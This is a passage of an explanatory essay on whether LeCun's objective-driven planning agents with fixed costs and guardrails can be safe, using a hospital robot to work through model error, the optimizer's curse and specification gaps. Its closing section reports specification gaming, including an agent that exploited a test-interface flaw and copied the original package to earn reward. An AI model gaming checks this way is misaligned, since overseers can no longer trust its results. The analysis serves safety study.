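# Can fixed objectives and hard-coded guardrails make a planning agent safe?

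## How a planner with a fixed cost works, and why its guardrails are said to make it safe

Objective-driven AI is Yann LeCun's name for a proposed design in which a machine predicts the results of its possible actions, scores those predictions against objectives its designers wrote, and takes the action that scores best. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs the startup AMI Labs. He claims that such machines could be safe "by construction". Some of their objectives would be guardrails, terms meant to keep the machine away from harmful states whatever its task, and he says the machine could not choose an action that bypassed them. He offers the design as an alternative to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn how to behave from examples and human ratings.

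The machine needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. It also needs a cost, a function that gives each predicted state a number, where lower is better. A planner then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost is fixed if the designers set it and learning does not change it.

Little of this design is new. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) traces planning with predictive models to the control engineering of the 1950s and presents his paper as an assembly of existing ideas. But he is more ambitious than those engineers were. He wants a world model that learns from video and other sensor data and can be used for many tasks, and he makes a safety claim about the whole system.

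### The planning loop

A hospital delivery robot has to carry medicine down a corridor to a ward without hitting anyone, and a nurse is walking towards it.

The robot's sensors feed a perception module, which estimates the present state: where the robot stands, where the nurse is, how fast she is moving. In a learned system this estimate is a latent state, a long list of numbers whose meaning comes out of training, and no single number has to stand for "nurse". The planner proposes a sequence of actions, say ten moves of half a second each. Those ten steps are the horizon. The world model predicts the state after the first move, then uses that prediction to work out the state after the second, and so on to the end:

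s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost function scores each predicted state, and the sum is the price of the plan:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Next, the planner changes the moves to lower F. If the model and the cost are smooth functions, it can calculate which small change to each move lowers F fastest. If they have jumps, it can search through separate alternatives, much as a chess program does. Once the planner finds a sequence with a low F, the robot carries out only the first move (or the first few), observes its surroundings again, and makes a new plan from where it is now.

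Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, describes his multistep scheme as identical to it. Replanning matters because the robot's guess about where the nurse will be in five seconds may be poor. The robot acts on only the first half second of its plan and can then correct the rest. But replanning cannot undo a move or help with trouble beyond the planning horizon. If a loaded robot needs six seconds to stop and plans only five ahead, its plans can look harmless until it is too late to brake.

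The nurse may also turn left or right, and nothing in the corridor determines which, so LeCun's world model produces several possible futures. In his 2022 paper, the planner minimises the average cost over these futures, or a combination of the average and variance to reduce risk. The Harvard slides add planning for the worst case. Two possibilities at each of ten steps already give 1,024 futures, so a planner with a longer horizon or more possibilities has to sample or prune them. It then evaluates its guardrails only on the futures it examines.

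### LeCun's architecture

The 2022 paper includes this loop in a larger design. Besides perception, the world model and a short-term memory, the design has an actor, LeCun's term for the planner, and a configurator, which prepares all the other modules for the task. The cost module has two parts. One is the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and cannot be trained. It measures what LeCun calls the agent's "discomfort", which for a robot could come from excessive force on its body, dangerous heat or a draining battery. His reason for fixing it is that learning or outside modification could otherwise make the agent's behaviour collapse or drift towards something bad.

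The other half, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost, so that the planner does not have to simulate as far ahead with the world model. If the hospital robot plans only five seconds ahead, it cannot foresee that the left-hand corridor ends at a locked door, but a critic with enough experience could still assign that corridor a high cost. For training, the memory stores states with their times and intrinsic costs. Training then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate at one state and the intrinsic cost recorded a little later. Some of the stored states may be ones the world model predicted during planning, so the model's errors can affect the critic's estimates.

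LeCun writes the total as a sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each IC is one hard-wired drive, each TC is one learned estimate, and the configurator sets the weights u and v to make the agent concentrate on one subgoal or another. The intrinsic terms are fixed, but their weights can change from task to task and the critic changes with experience, so the cost the planner minimises is only partly fixed. LeCun suggests limiting the configurator's influence on the intrinsic cost to simple weights, because anything more elaborate could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". But even a simple weight can be set to zero, so unless the designers lock the weights on the guardrail terms, the configurator could switch a guardrail off without changing the term itself.

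The intrinsic cost is a sum that includes other terms besides the guardrails. LeCun's examples include curiosity, a drive to have visible effects on the world, and pleasure in human company and praise.

The full planning loop, which LeCun calls Mode-2, is slow and occupies the agent's only world model. He therefore has the agent plan a task in Mode-2, then train a policy module to produce the resulting actions directly from the perceived state. In this faster mode, called Mode-1, the agent picks actions without consulting the world model or the cost. A robot that had rounded the same corner a thousand times would presumably do it this way. The guardrails then protect only indirectly, to the extent that the policy has accurately copied plans that respected them.

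By 2024 LeCun had made the safety part more specific. His slides separate a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, from guardrail objectives, which he describes as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". He applies the guardrail costs to the entire predicted trajectory. If the planner scored only the final state, it could rate highly a route that knocked over a patient in the fourth step and reached the ward door in the tenth. The slides also show planning at several levels of detail, where a high-level plan ("take the lift to the third floor") sets subtasks for a lower-level one. The guardrails apply at every level.

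### Penalty or constraint

A guardrail in a planner can be a penalty or a constraint. A penalty is added to a plan's cost, so the planner may still choose a plan that incurs it if the plan's other costs are low enough. A constraint is a condition that every accepted plan must meet, so the planner rejects any plan predicted to break it, however low that plan's cost.

Suppose the robot is 20 metres from the ward. Its task cost is the distance left at the end of the horizon, in metres, and its guardrail applies to predicted states in which someone is less than half a metre from the robot. If the guardrail is a penalty, it adds w to the cost for each such state. The robot can keep going and brush past the nurse, or wait for her to pass.

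| Plan | Metres left | Predicted states too close | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 10 | With a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 14 | 2 | 16 | 34 | Rejected |
| Wait | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | Accepted |

With w = 1 the robot brushes past her, as designed, because four metres of progress outweigh the penalty for two close passes. Any weight above 2 would reverse the choice here, but a corridor with more progress to gain would need a higher weight. The constraint rules out close passes in every corridor. But if a child runs up to the robot and every available plan has her within half a metre, a planner with a penalty can still choose the least bad plan, while a planner with the constraint has no permitted plan. The designers must decide in advance what the robot does in that case. Stopping is the obvious choice, though less so if the robot would block a fire door.

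LeCun's texts treat guardrails as penalties in their mathematical descriptions. The 2022 paper uses a weighted sum, and the planner in the slides minimises the guardrail objectives along with the task objective. Meta AI's plain-language account of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), mentions "hard-coded behavioral constraints" but lists violating them as one more source of discomfort, alongside damage to the agent. When LeCun argues that the design is safe, however, he tends to call the guardrails constraints. The blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a post in which he answers Yoshua Bengio's case for AI without goals of its own and writes that the system "must abide by the safety guardrail constraints".

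An infinite penalty in the sum would amount to a hard constraint. But LeCun would like every module to be smooth so that the planner can follow slopes downhill, and a jump to infinity has no slope to follow. He allows other search methods for cost functions with jumps, so hard constraints would fit the architecture, with some extra computation. As published, the sum makes the robot avoid people unless the other terms outweigh the penalty for not doing so, which is a weaker guarantee than the word "must" implies.

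### The case for safety by construction

The fairest reading of LeCun treats guardrails as constraints, or gives them weights so large that no task can outweigh them. On that reading, his argument is strong. He lists four ways to get a machine to behave as intended: program a response to each situation, write an objective and let the machine find the behaviour, train it to copy an expert, or have it infer the objective an expert seems to be pursuing. He prefers writing the objective because it takes less engineering than programming a full set of responses and holds up better when conditions change. For example, the rule "stop if someone is in front" does not cover a wheelchair coming up from behind, but a cost on closeness does, even if nobody anticipated the wheelchair.

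An objective of this kind is also explicit. Hospital staff could read the half-metre rule, say that it is too small for patients on crutches, and have it changed. Nobody can do that with a tendency spread across the billions of weights of a language model. The agent's plans are explicit too, which *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post about the 2022 paper, describes as a large advantage because a supervisor could check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent executes it. This check requires people to understand the world model's internal states, and several commenters on the post doubt that they can.

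Fine-tuning shapes a language model before it is used, leaving it with dispositions that an unusual prompt may or may not trigger, whereas a Mode-2 planner applies the guardrail to each plan it considers. A doctor can change the task cost by telling the robot to hurry, but if the guardrail is locked, no instruction can change it. This is what LeCun means by control "by design, not by fine-tuning".

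The last argument for the planner is that it does not need an example of the right behaviour for every situation. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation between LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that however many questions a company trains its language model to answer, there is "always a long tail" of others, for which the model produces nonsense. If the robot has never come across a patient dragging a drip stand, it can still predict where the two will be in a second and keep clear. But LeCun noted in 2022 that the quality of a world model will depend greatly on the diversity of the sequences it learns from. If those sequences include no drip stands, the model may predict that the stand stays put when the patient moves. Still, footage of how things move is far easier to get than expert demonstrations of what to do.

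LeCun's slides also contain a more mathematical but weaker argument against language models. If each word-piece has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of a hundred pieces has about a 37% chance of being correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing later repairs them. The argument also applies to world models, which can accumulate error over the planning horizon when they use their own predictions as input, even if replanning gives them a fresh start at every step.

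LeCun named some of these guardrails while still at Meta, in a LinkedIn post responding to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have something like maternal instincts. He thinks two are imperative, submission to humans and empathy, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He also wanted many simple ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* quotes "Don't run people over" and a warning against swinging an arm near people, especially with a kitchen knife in hand. LeCun compares all these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

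Some of these are much easier to write down than others. A rule against running people over is nearly as easy as the half-metre rule. Submission is harder, because the rule must specify whom the robot obeys when a nurse tells it to wait and a patient tells it to move. For empathy, the 2022 paper offers little more than the idea that the agent should find human pain unpleasant and human joy rewarding, which leaves open how the agent would recognise either.

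Apart from his reply to Bengio, LeCun's public remarks in 2026 have been more about prediction than about guardrails. In April he complained at Brown University that almost none of the AI agents now popular can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous", as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports. Guardrails do not come up in his conversation with Manyika. The closest he gets to safety there is saying that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, and that people will remain the boss of machines cleverer than themselves because people will tell them what to work on. AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March, is building world models for uses that include industrial control, robotics and health care. At the VivaTech conference in June,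 according to Observer, LeCun said the company's systems will learn from reality, predict what happens next and choose the best actions on that basis. This account describes the planning loop but not what the cost will contain.

### The usual reply

Critics mostly accept that the loop would do what LeCun describes, but they have doubts about the cost and the world model it would use. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design is safe only if someone works out how to write an intrinsic cost that leads to good behaviour, which remains an open problem. A commenter under *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* cannot see why LeCun's paper passes over the difficulty of specifying human values. Another asks how a hard-coded term could reliably identify humans in a world model whose internal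 representations keep changing as it learns.

LeCun concedes part of this. His 2024 list of problems to solve includes planning with inaccurate world models, and in particular "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space". In the same slides, he proposes to solve the alignment problem through trial and error and testing in sandboxes. He adds that societies already know how to design objectives for powerful entities, because they do it when they make laws. These answers are reasonable but hard to reconcile with "safe by construction". Legislatures amend laws because the first version often misses something, and if a system's guardrails take trial and error to get right, having guardrails is not enough to make it safe.

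The claim to be tested, then, is that a planner with a fixed cost and guardrails will keep people safe if its world model is accurate about the plans it actually chooses, and if its cost ranks outcomes roughly as the people concerned would. The hospital robot could fail to meet either condition. It might predict that the nurse will keep walking when she is about to stop, and run into her while following a plan that, according to its predictions, broke no rule. Or it might predict everything correctly and keep the required half metre from every person in the corridor, but park across the door that the emergency team needs.

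## What the safety argument requires of the model and the cost

A planner compares plans by one number, their predicted cost. The people in the corridor care about a different number, how bad the outcome turns out to be. For any plan the robot carries out, the two are related by a simple sum:

harm = predicted cost + model error + specification gap

Harm here means how bad the people concerned would judge the real outcome to be, on the same scale as the cost. Model error is the coded cost of what really happens minus the coded cost of what the world model predicted. The specification gap is the harm minus the coded cost of what really happens. When these definitions are substituted into the right-hand side, everything cancels except the harm, so the sum is exact for every plan and every robot. When the future is uncertain, the predicted cost is an average over the futures in the model, and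 the other quantities are averages over the futures that could really occur.

Suppose the robot is 20 metres from the ward, and its cost function adds a penalty of 10 for each state in which someone is too close. Its model predicts that the nurse will keep walking, so continuing has no close passes and a predicted cost of 14, against 18 for waiting. The robot continues. The nurse stops, and the robot spends two states within half a metre of her, which raises the coded cost to 34. The robot also stops across the door that the emergency team needs. The cost function has no term for doors, but the ward staff would put the harm of the whole episode at 60. Of that 60, 14 is predicted cost, 20 comes from model error and 26 comes from the specification gap.

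If the model error on a plan is at most m and the specification gap is at most g, the harm is at most the predicted cost plus m plus g. When m and g are small, a low predicted cost is good evidence of safety. If either has no limit, a plan with a predicted cost of zero could still do any amount of harm. Strictly, only their sum needs a limit, because the two can offset each other, though no designer could rely on that happening. For example, a model that places people closer to the robot than they are might happen to keep it away from a door that the cost ignores.

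The planner lowers only the predicted cost. More search doesn't change the model error or specification gap of a given plan, but it can change which plan the robot ends up with, and that matters a great deal.

### How model error grows with the horizon

Engineers can measure a world model's error most easily over a single step. A convenient measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model gives the nurse a 2% chance of stopping in the next half second and the real chance is 5%, the distance is at least 0.03. Suppose the distance is at most ε in every state and for every action the robot takes.

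Now imagine the real corridor and the modelled one running side by side under the same plan. Two distributions at distance ε have 1 − ε of their probability in common, so it is possible to pair the random outcomes in such a way that both corridors move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. If they have agreed so far, they are in the same situation and the pairing works again. The chance that they agree for all H steps is then at least (1 − ε)^H. A collision can happen in one corridor and not in the other only if they have parted, so the two probabilities of a collision differ by at most

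1 − (1 − ε)^H

For small errors this is roughly H times ε. The hospital robot's moves last half a second each, which gives these figures:

| Error per step (ε) | Steps (H) | Time covered | Most the collision risk can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 5 seconds | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 50 seconds | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 63% |
| 0.000000001 | 1,000 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | About 1 in a million |

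The robot plans only ten steps ahead, so the top row applies to any one plan. Replanning keeps prediction errors from piling up, but the risk of a collision still builds up over the journey. Even if the model predicts no chance of a collision on the next move, the real chance may be as high as ε, and a robot that makes 1,000 moves takes that chance 1,000 times. To keep the added risk of an eight-minute trip under one in a million, the designers would need a per-step error of about one in a billion. Figures this strict are relevant because LeCun compares the safety he has in mind with that of aeroplanes, achieved through careful engineering and regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

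The bound belongs to a family of results called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, where they needed to know how accurate a learner's model must be for it to come close to the best possible behaviour in an unknown environment after a reasonable number of steps. Their lemma shows that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns nearly the same total payoff in the model as in reality, provided that every transition probability and payoff in the model is close enough to the true one. The permitted error is of the order of (tolerance / NTG)², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible payoff, so doubling the number of states requires a model four times as accurate.

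Later versions measure the error of the whole next-state distribution, so the bound no longer depends on the number of states. It still depends on the horizon, which matters more for a running total than for a single collision. If the cost function penalizes every half second spent too close to someone, a wrong prediction at the first step can affect the penalty at every later step. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.001 and a penalty of at most 1 per step, the standard bound on the total error is 0.001 × (99 + 98 + … + 1), or about 5. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples that figure. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this quadratic growth as the lemma's main point about model error.

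When errors are larger, the standard formula overcounts because it adds a fresh error at every step, even though two distributions over futures can't diverge further once they no longer overlap. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the distributions still overlap, which is the reasoning behind (1 − ε)^H. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the largest possible total is 100. With a per-step distance of 0.01, the older formula allows an error of 99, which rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr's formula allows an error of just under 50.

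They also use a world with just two states to prove that no tighter bound is possible knowing only ε. Applied to the corridor, the modelled robot stays in the safe state forever, while the real one moves from the safe state to a collision with probability ε at every step. The model predicts no collisions, but the real probability of a collision within H steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that improvement has to come from what the model is trained to get right, since tighter analysis can add little.

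But this is a worst case, which assumes that every error, at every step, hides a collision. Most of a real model's errors will be about things that don't affect anyone's safety, and some will exaggerate the danger. Total variation can also exaggerate small errors in position. If the model is certain that the nurse will be 3.00 metres away and she is certain to be 3.01 metres away, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, even though a centimetre hardly matters. A robot that misses the one-in-a-billion target may still be safe, but its designers cannot use this argument to show it.

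In their conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss why accurate, detailed predictions get harder the further ahead they reach. LeCun's answer is to make long-range predictions at a higher level of abstraction, leaving out many of the details. A model that ignores the nurse's exact stride has fewer ways to be wrong, but it becomes dangerous if it also ignores details that matter for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and yet differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. For example, two nurses may have the same position and speed, but if one of them is supporting a patient, she cannot jump aside.

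How quickly real models deteriorate is an empirical question. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as world models and predict whether an agent's present or later actions would break a safety rule. Their safety predictions were substantially worse at longer horizons. The models made these predictions in text, about recorded office-style and household tasks, so the rate of decline may not carry over to predictions of a robot's latent states.

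A planner that fails on distant goals does not necessarily have a bad world model. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner's success rate fell from 94% to 26% when its goals were four times as far away. With the same world model and a planning cost that had learned how reachable a goal is, it succeeded 98% of the time at both distances. With another version of the model, whose one-step error was about three and a half times as large, the learned cost reached only 34%, while a much cruder cost based on position reached 70%. So the best cost depended on how accurate the model was. These figures measure success at reaching goals, not at avoiding harm, but it makes sense to try another cost before blaming the model for a long-range failure.

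### Why average accuracy is not enough

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a version of the lemma that seems much easier for designers to satisfy. Its bound depends on the model's error averaged over the states and actions that the policy would visit in the model, so errors elsewhere don't count. If the robot never plans a route through the laundry, errors in its model of the laundry don't affect the bound.

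The planner uses the model to decide where the plan goes, so the plan can go beyond the situations in which engineers measured the model's average error. Their data might come from a month of slow drives down the middle of the corridor. The survey's second form of the simulation lemma therefore has one term for the model's error on the collected data and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected them. A plan to squeeze between a bed and the wall at full speed departs a long way, so a low average error on the slow drives gives little reassurance about it.

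Search adds a bias even when the model is equally reliable everywhere. Smith and Winkler (2006) identified this bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which concerns decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the recommended option will be too high on average, because an option is more likely to be recommended if its value was overestimated.

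The proof takes two lines, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, presents it, and it translates easily into costs. Call the plan with the lowest predicted cost the winner, and the plan with the lowest real cost the best. The winner's real cost is at least the best plan's real cost, and the winner's predicted cost is at most the best plan's predicted cost. Hence

real cost of winner − predicted cost of winner ≥ real cost of best − predicted cost of best

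The right-hand side averages zero because the prediction for the best plan is unbiased. The left-hand side, the model's error on the plan the robot carries out, therefore averages zero or more. So even an unbiased model can be systematically optimistic about the plans it is used to choose.

The size of the effect depends on how many plans the planner compares. If all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner is the most flattering of n random draws:

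| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If the predicted costs are typically off by 2 points, the plan with the lowest predicted cost among 1,000 will on average turn out about 6.5 points worse than predicted. A more thorough search widens this gap, although each further increase takes many more plans.

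The robot can overrate the plan it picks without having picked badly. In the table all the plans are equally good, so its only error is in what it expects from the plan. That error still matters, because a safety argument relies on the expectation. Real differences between the plans reduce the overrating, because the chosen plan is then more often the one that is actually the best. The reduction is slower than Smith and Winkler first calculated. Their 2007 correction gives an average overrating of 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, where the original article had 0.22. At three standard deviations apart, the overrating falls to 0.07.

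Correlated errors also weaken the curse. A world model evaluates every plan with the same weights, so if it underestimates the nurse's walking speed in one plan, it probably does so in every plan in which she appears. An error shared by all the plans doesn't make any of them look better than the others, so picking the best of a thousand similar plans may be like picking the best of a few dozen independent ones. The robot will still misjudge the nurse's speed whichever plan it picks.

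Hard guardrails have the same problem. Suppose the planner rejects every plan that its model predicts will bring the robot too close to someone, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misclassifying an unsafe plan as safe. If a search considers 1,000 unsafe plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The planner will choose that plan only if it scores better than all the safe ones. But in a corridor, unsafe plans often have a lower task cost because passing close to people saves several metres.

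If a search includes 1,000 unsafe candidates and the model misreads each one less than once in a billion times, the chance of a misreading in that search is below one in a million, whether or not the errors are independent. But the robot searches every half second, or 57,600 times in an eight-hour shift. Even at one in a million per search, the chance of at least one misreading in a shift could reach almost 6%.

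This arithmetic assumes that the candidate plans are a random sample. A planner that follows the slope of the cost function instead keeps adjusting its moves to lower the predicted cost, even when that cost falls only because the model is making errors. Experimenters have observed this problem, called model exploitation, in learned models, and it can make the outcome worse than the random-sample figures.

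A single accuracy score can hide all this. If 10 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, a model that labels every action safe is 99% accurate but detects no danger. In a less extreme case, models tested by Zhao and colleagues missed a substantial share of the risky cases but still had fairly strong overall accuracy, because most of the recorded actions were harmless and easy to label. The useful figure for a guardrail is how often the model labels a dangerous plan safe, especially among the plans the agent selects.

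### A wrong model can still be safe

LeCun's planner could be safe even if its model or its cost function is not good. The usual reply to him, that the planner is safe only if both are good, is therefore too strong if taken literally, though it is a sensible warning.

An inaccurate model does not always make a robot more dangerous. If a robot's model adds half a metre to the width of everyone it detects, its predictions are wrong every time it meets somebody, but it gives people more room as a result. In the sum, its model error is negative, so the real cost is lower than the predicted one. A weak body also limits some harms. A slow foam robot that weighs two kilograms could not break anyone's ankle even if its model and cost were both very bad, though it could still block a fire door. Model errors about plans that the planner would never choose also affect nobody, even when they are large.

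What the argument needs is a one-sided bound. For the plans the robot carries out, the model error and the specification gap together must not exceed some known amount b. The sum then gives

harm ≤ predicted cost + b

Conversely, if harm never exceeds predicted cost by more than b, the two error terms never add up to more than b. So the one-sided bound is both necessary and sufficient for a promise of this form. If the foam robot can do at most 5 points of harm and predicted costs are never negative, it satisfies the bound with b = 5, however bad its model is.

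The usual simulation lemma loses this distinction because it bounds the absolute value of the error, which treats a phantom pedestrian in the model as no better than a missing one. The lemma is derived from an exact equation, given in Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course, that keeps the sign of the difference between a policy's real and modelled value.

Kearns and Singh also gave an early one-sided result. Their learner keeps a list of states it has visited often enough to model accurately. For planning, it replaces all the others with a dead end that gives no reward. Real rewards are never negative, so this false assumption about the unfamiliar states cannot make the model overestimate a plan's reward, though small errors about the familiar states still can. The hospital robot could use a simple form of this pessimistic planning by treating any unfamiliar part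 of the corridor as though a person were standing there.

Overstating danger is safe only where stopping is harmless. A robot that predicts a person in every doorway will wait all day and never deliver the medicine. If a patient suffers as a result, that is also harm, and a cost function that gives delay little weight won't adequately account for it. The model's caution then leads to harm through the specification gap.

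The bound has to hold only for the plans the planner actually chooses, so the designers do not have to model everything correctly. But they do not know in advance which plans it will choose, and the search favours plans whose cost the model understates. A margin that covers 99.9% of randomly selected plans may cover far fewer of the chosen ones. The designers therefore need a margin that holds for every plan the planner could choose, or a separate check on each chosen plan that does not share the model's mistakes.

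The safety argument does not require a good planner. The bound applies to whatever plan the robot carries out, so it covers a mediocre plan from a poor search just as well as an excellent one, provided the plan's predicted cost is low enough.

### What else can go wrong

Suppose the designers have their one-sided bound and the robot has found a plan with a low predicted cost. They have then shown that the plan would do little harm over its horizon if the robot starts in the state it believes it is in and follows the plan, but either condition can fail.

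Kearns and Singh assume that the learner can observe the state of its environment, and they concede that this may be impractical. The hospital robot has to estimate the state from its sensors. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. Its internal state no longer tracks the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. This might happen even if the model predicts motion perfectly. If the estimate of the present state is at a total variation distance δ from the truth, the bound on the difference in collision risk becomes 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − ε)^H. With δ = 0.01, the bound stays at 1% or more however small the prediction error ε is, so reducing that error to one in a billion would not make up for the robot failing to notice one child in a hundred.

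Harm can also come after the last predicted step, as with the loaded robot that cannot stop within its five-second horizon. An action can be harmless in itself but leave the agent with no good next move. In a simulated driving test, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) compared guardrails for agents built from language models. A short-sighted guardrail had a failure rate of 55.6%, against 18.8% for one trained on the long-term consequences of actions. The gap was far smaller when both kinds of guardrail had privileged information (16.2% against 13.2%), so in that test short-sightedness seems to have mattered most when the information was also poor. Zhao and colleagues gave agents predictions that a sandbox had already verified for the action in question, but the agents still broke safety rules later in the task.

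One old remedy in control engineering is to accept only plans that end in a state from which the robot could stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still out of everyone's way. A five-second plan can then support a claim about safety after those five seconds. But the designers have to know which states are safe indefinitely, and that can be hard to determine, for example when a robot is parked in a hospital.

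LeCun's design relies on the learned critic to estimate costs beyond the planning horizon. The total error then includes the critic's mistakes as well as the model's. The planner uses both to search for the plan with the lowest estimated cost, so the optimiser's curse applies to the critic too. If the critic rates a dead-end corridor too favourably, the robot will tend to go there.

The fast Mode-1 policy bypasses the world model and the cost, so the sum loses its first term because there is no predicted cost to compare with the harm. Wang and colleagues note that a policy trained on a world model's imagined experience can keep the biases it learned there even when it no longer uses the model. In the slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) says that AMI Labs' agentic systems plan by search, so the fast mode may matter less in those systems than in the 2022 design. But a robot that has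 to react to a stumbling patient within a tenth of a second may have time only for the fast mode.

The robot then has to carry out the move, and a wet floor can turn a planned stop into a slide. Computing the plan also takes time. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot that needs 0.3 seconds to settle on a plan travels 45 centimetres before it starts to act, which is nearly the whole of its half-metre margin. The designers can include slippage and delay in the world model, in which case any mistakes in modelling them count as model error. If the model treats every command as though the wheels obeyed it exactly and at once, its predictions won't match the robot's actual movement.

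Finally, there may be no safe plan. LeCun's slides describe actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", which assumes that some action satisfies them. When the child runs up to the robot, a perfect model will correctly predict a high cost for every available move. The bound still holds, but it guarantees only that the forecast of harm is accurate. Sometimes the robot caused the situation by taking a blind corner too fast, and a longer horizon or a stricter rule about where plans may end would have prevented it. At other times the robot could not have prevented it, as when a porter pushes a bed into its path.

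Even when an acceptable plan exists, finding it takes time. Zhao and colleagues tested a version in which a gate blocked any action with bad predicted consequences and sent it back for revision. On the office-style tasks, all four language models they tried as agents followed the safety rules better with the gate, but processed about six times as much text per task. On the household tasks, the models processed about three times as much text, and for three of the four, the share of tasks that the researchers confirmed as both successful and safe fell. An office agent can usually stop and reconsider, but the hospital robot keeps moving while it reconsiders.

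## Checking whether the cost captures what people want

If the hospital robot's world model were perfect, including its probabilities for chance events, any harm beyond the predicted cost would come from the specification gap. No real robot will have such a model, but assuming one shows how much harm the cost can cause on its own.

### A penalty works as a price

The robot can take a shortcut through a busy waiting area. The shortcut saves 30 seconds, which the designers value at 30 units of cost, and carries a 1% chance of a collision. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the robot takes the shortcut. If the penalty is 5,000, the expected penalty is 50, and the robot goes the long way round.

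| Penalty for a collision | Expected penalty at 1% risk | Choice at 1% risk | Highest risk worth taking to save 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | Shortcut | 3% |
| 5,000 | 50 | Long way | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Long way | 0.03% |

If each second adds one unit of cost, the robot will accept a collision for every 83 minutes it saves, even with a seemingly prohibitive collision penalty of 5,000. If it meets forty shortcuts a day, each with a 0.5% risk of collision and a saving of more than 25 seconds, it will take them all and hit somebody about every five days. These collisions will happen even though its predictions are correct and its guardrail works as written.

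A hospital might accept some trade-off of this kind between speed and collisions, since porters already push heavy beds past frail people. But a single penalty for collisions treats brushing against a trolley the same as knocking over a patient with a new hip. A single penalty for delay has the same problem, because thirty seconds hardly matter for clean linen but can matter a great deal for adrenaline. The designers can set a separate penalty for each case, but then they have to get all the ratios between penalties right, since those ratios determine which plan the agent chooses.

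An unlimited penalty rules out the trade. Every route through a hospital carries some chance of a collision, so every route has an infinite expected cost. The robot therefore never moves if standing still carries no risk. But if somebody could walk into the parked robot, waiting also has an infinite expected cost, and the robot has no basis for choosing between plans.

The practical solution is to set a threshold, such as rejecting any plan with a collision risk above one in a million. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. And unless risks below the threshold also carry a finite penalty, the robot will accept a risk of 0.9 in a million to save one second.

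### Gaming the cost

Designers can set the wrong penalty for a harm they thought of, but specification gaming often starts with something they didn't think of. Researchers at DeepMind keep a public collection of cases, many of them now mainly of historical interest. In one, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a boat-racing agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this case, which dates from a decade ago.

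Similarly, if the delivery robot's task cost is the straight-line distance to the patient, it could park two metres from the bed, on the wrong side of the ward wall, and never deliver anything. Engineers would probably notice this within a few hours.

The half-metre guardrail has a less obvious loophole. People jump aside when a loaded robot comes at them fast, so driving straight at them could save time and still leave everyone more than half a metre away. A perfect world model would make the robot more dangerous here than a cruder one, because it would predict the jump. A model that assumed people keep walking as they were would predict a close pass and make the robot slow down.

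Recent agents find much more elaborate loopholes. OpenAI describes one whose task was to recreate a software package. It exploited an unknown vulnerability in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. Before going ahead, the agent asked in its written reasoning whether this was allowed.

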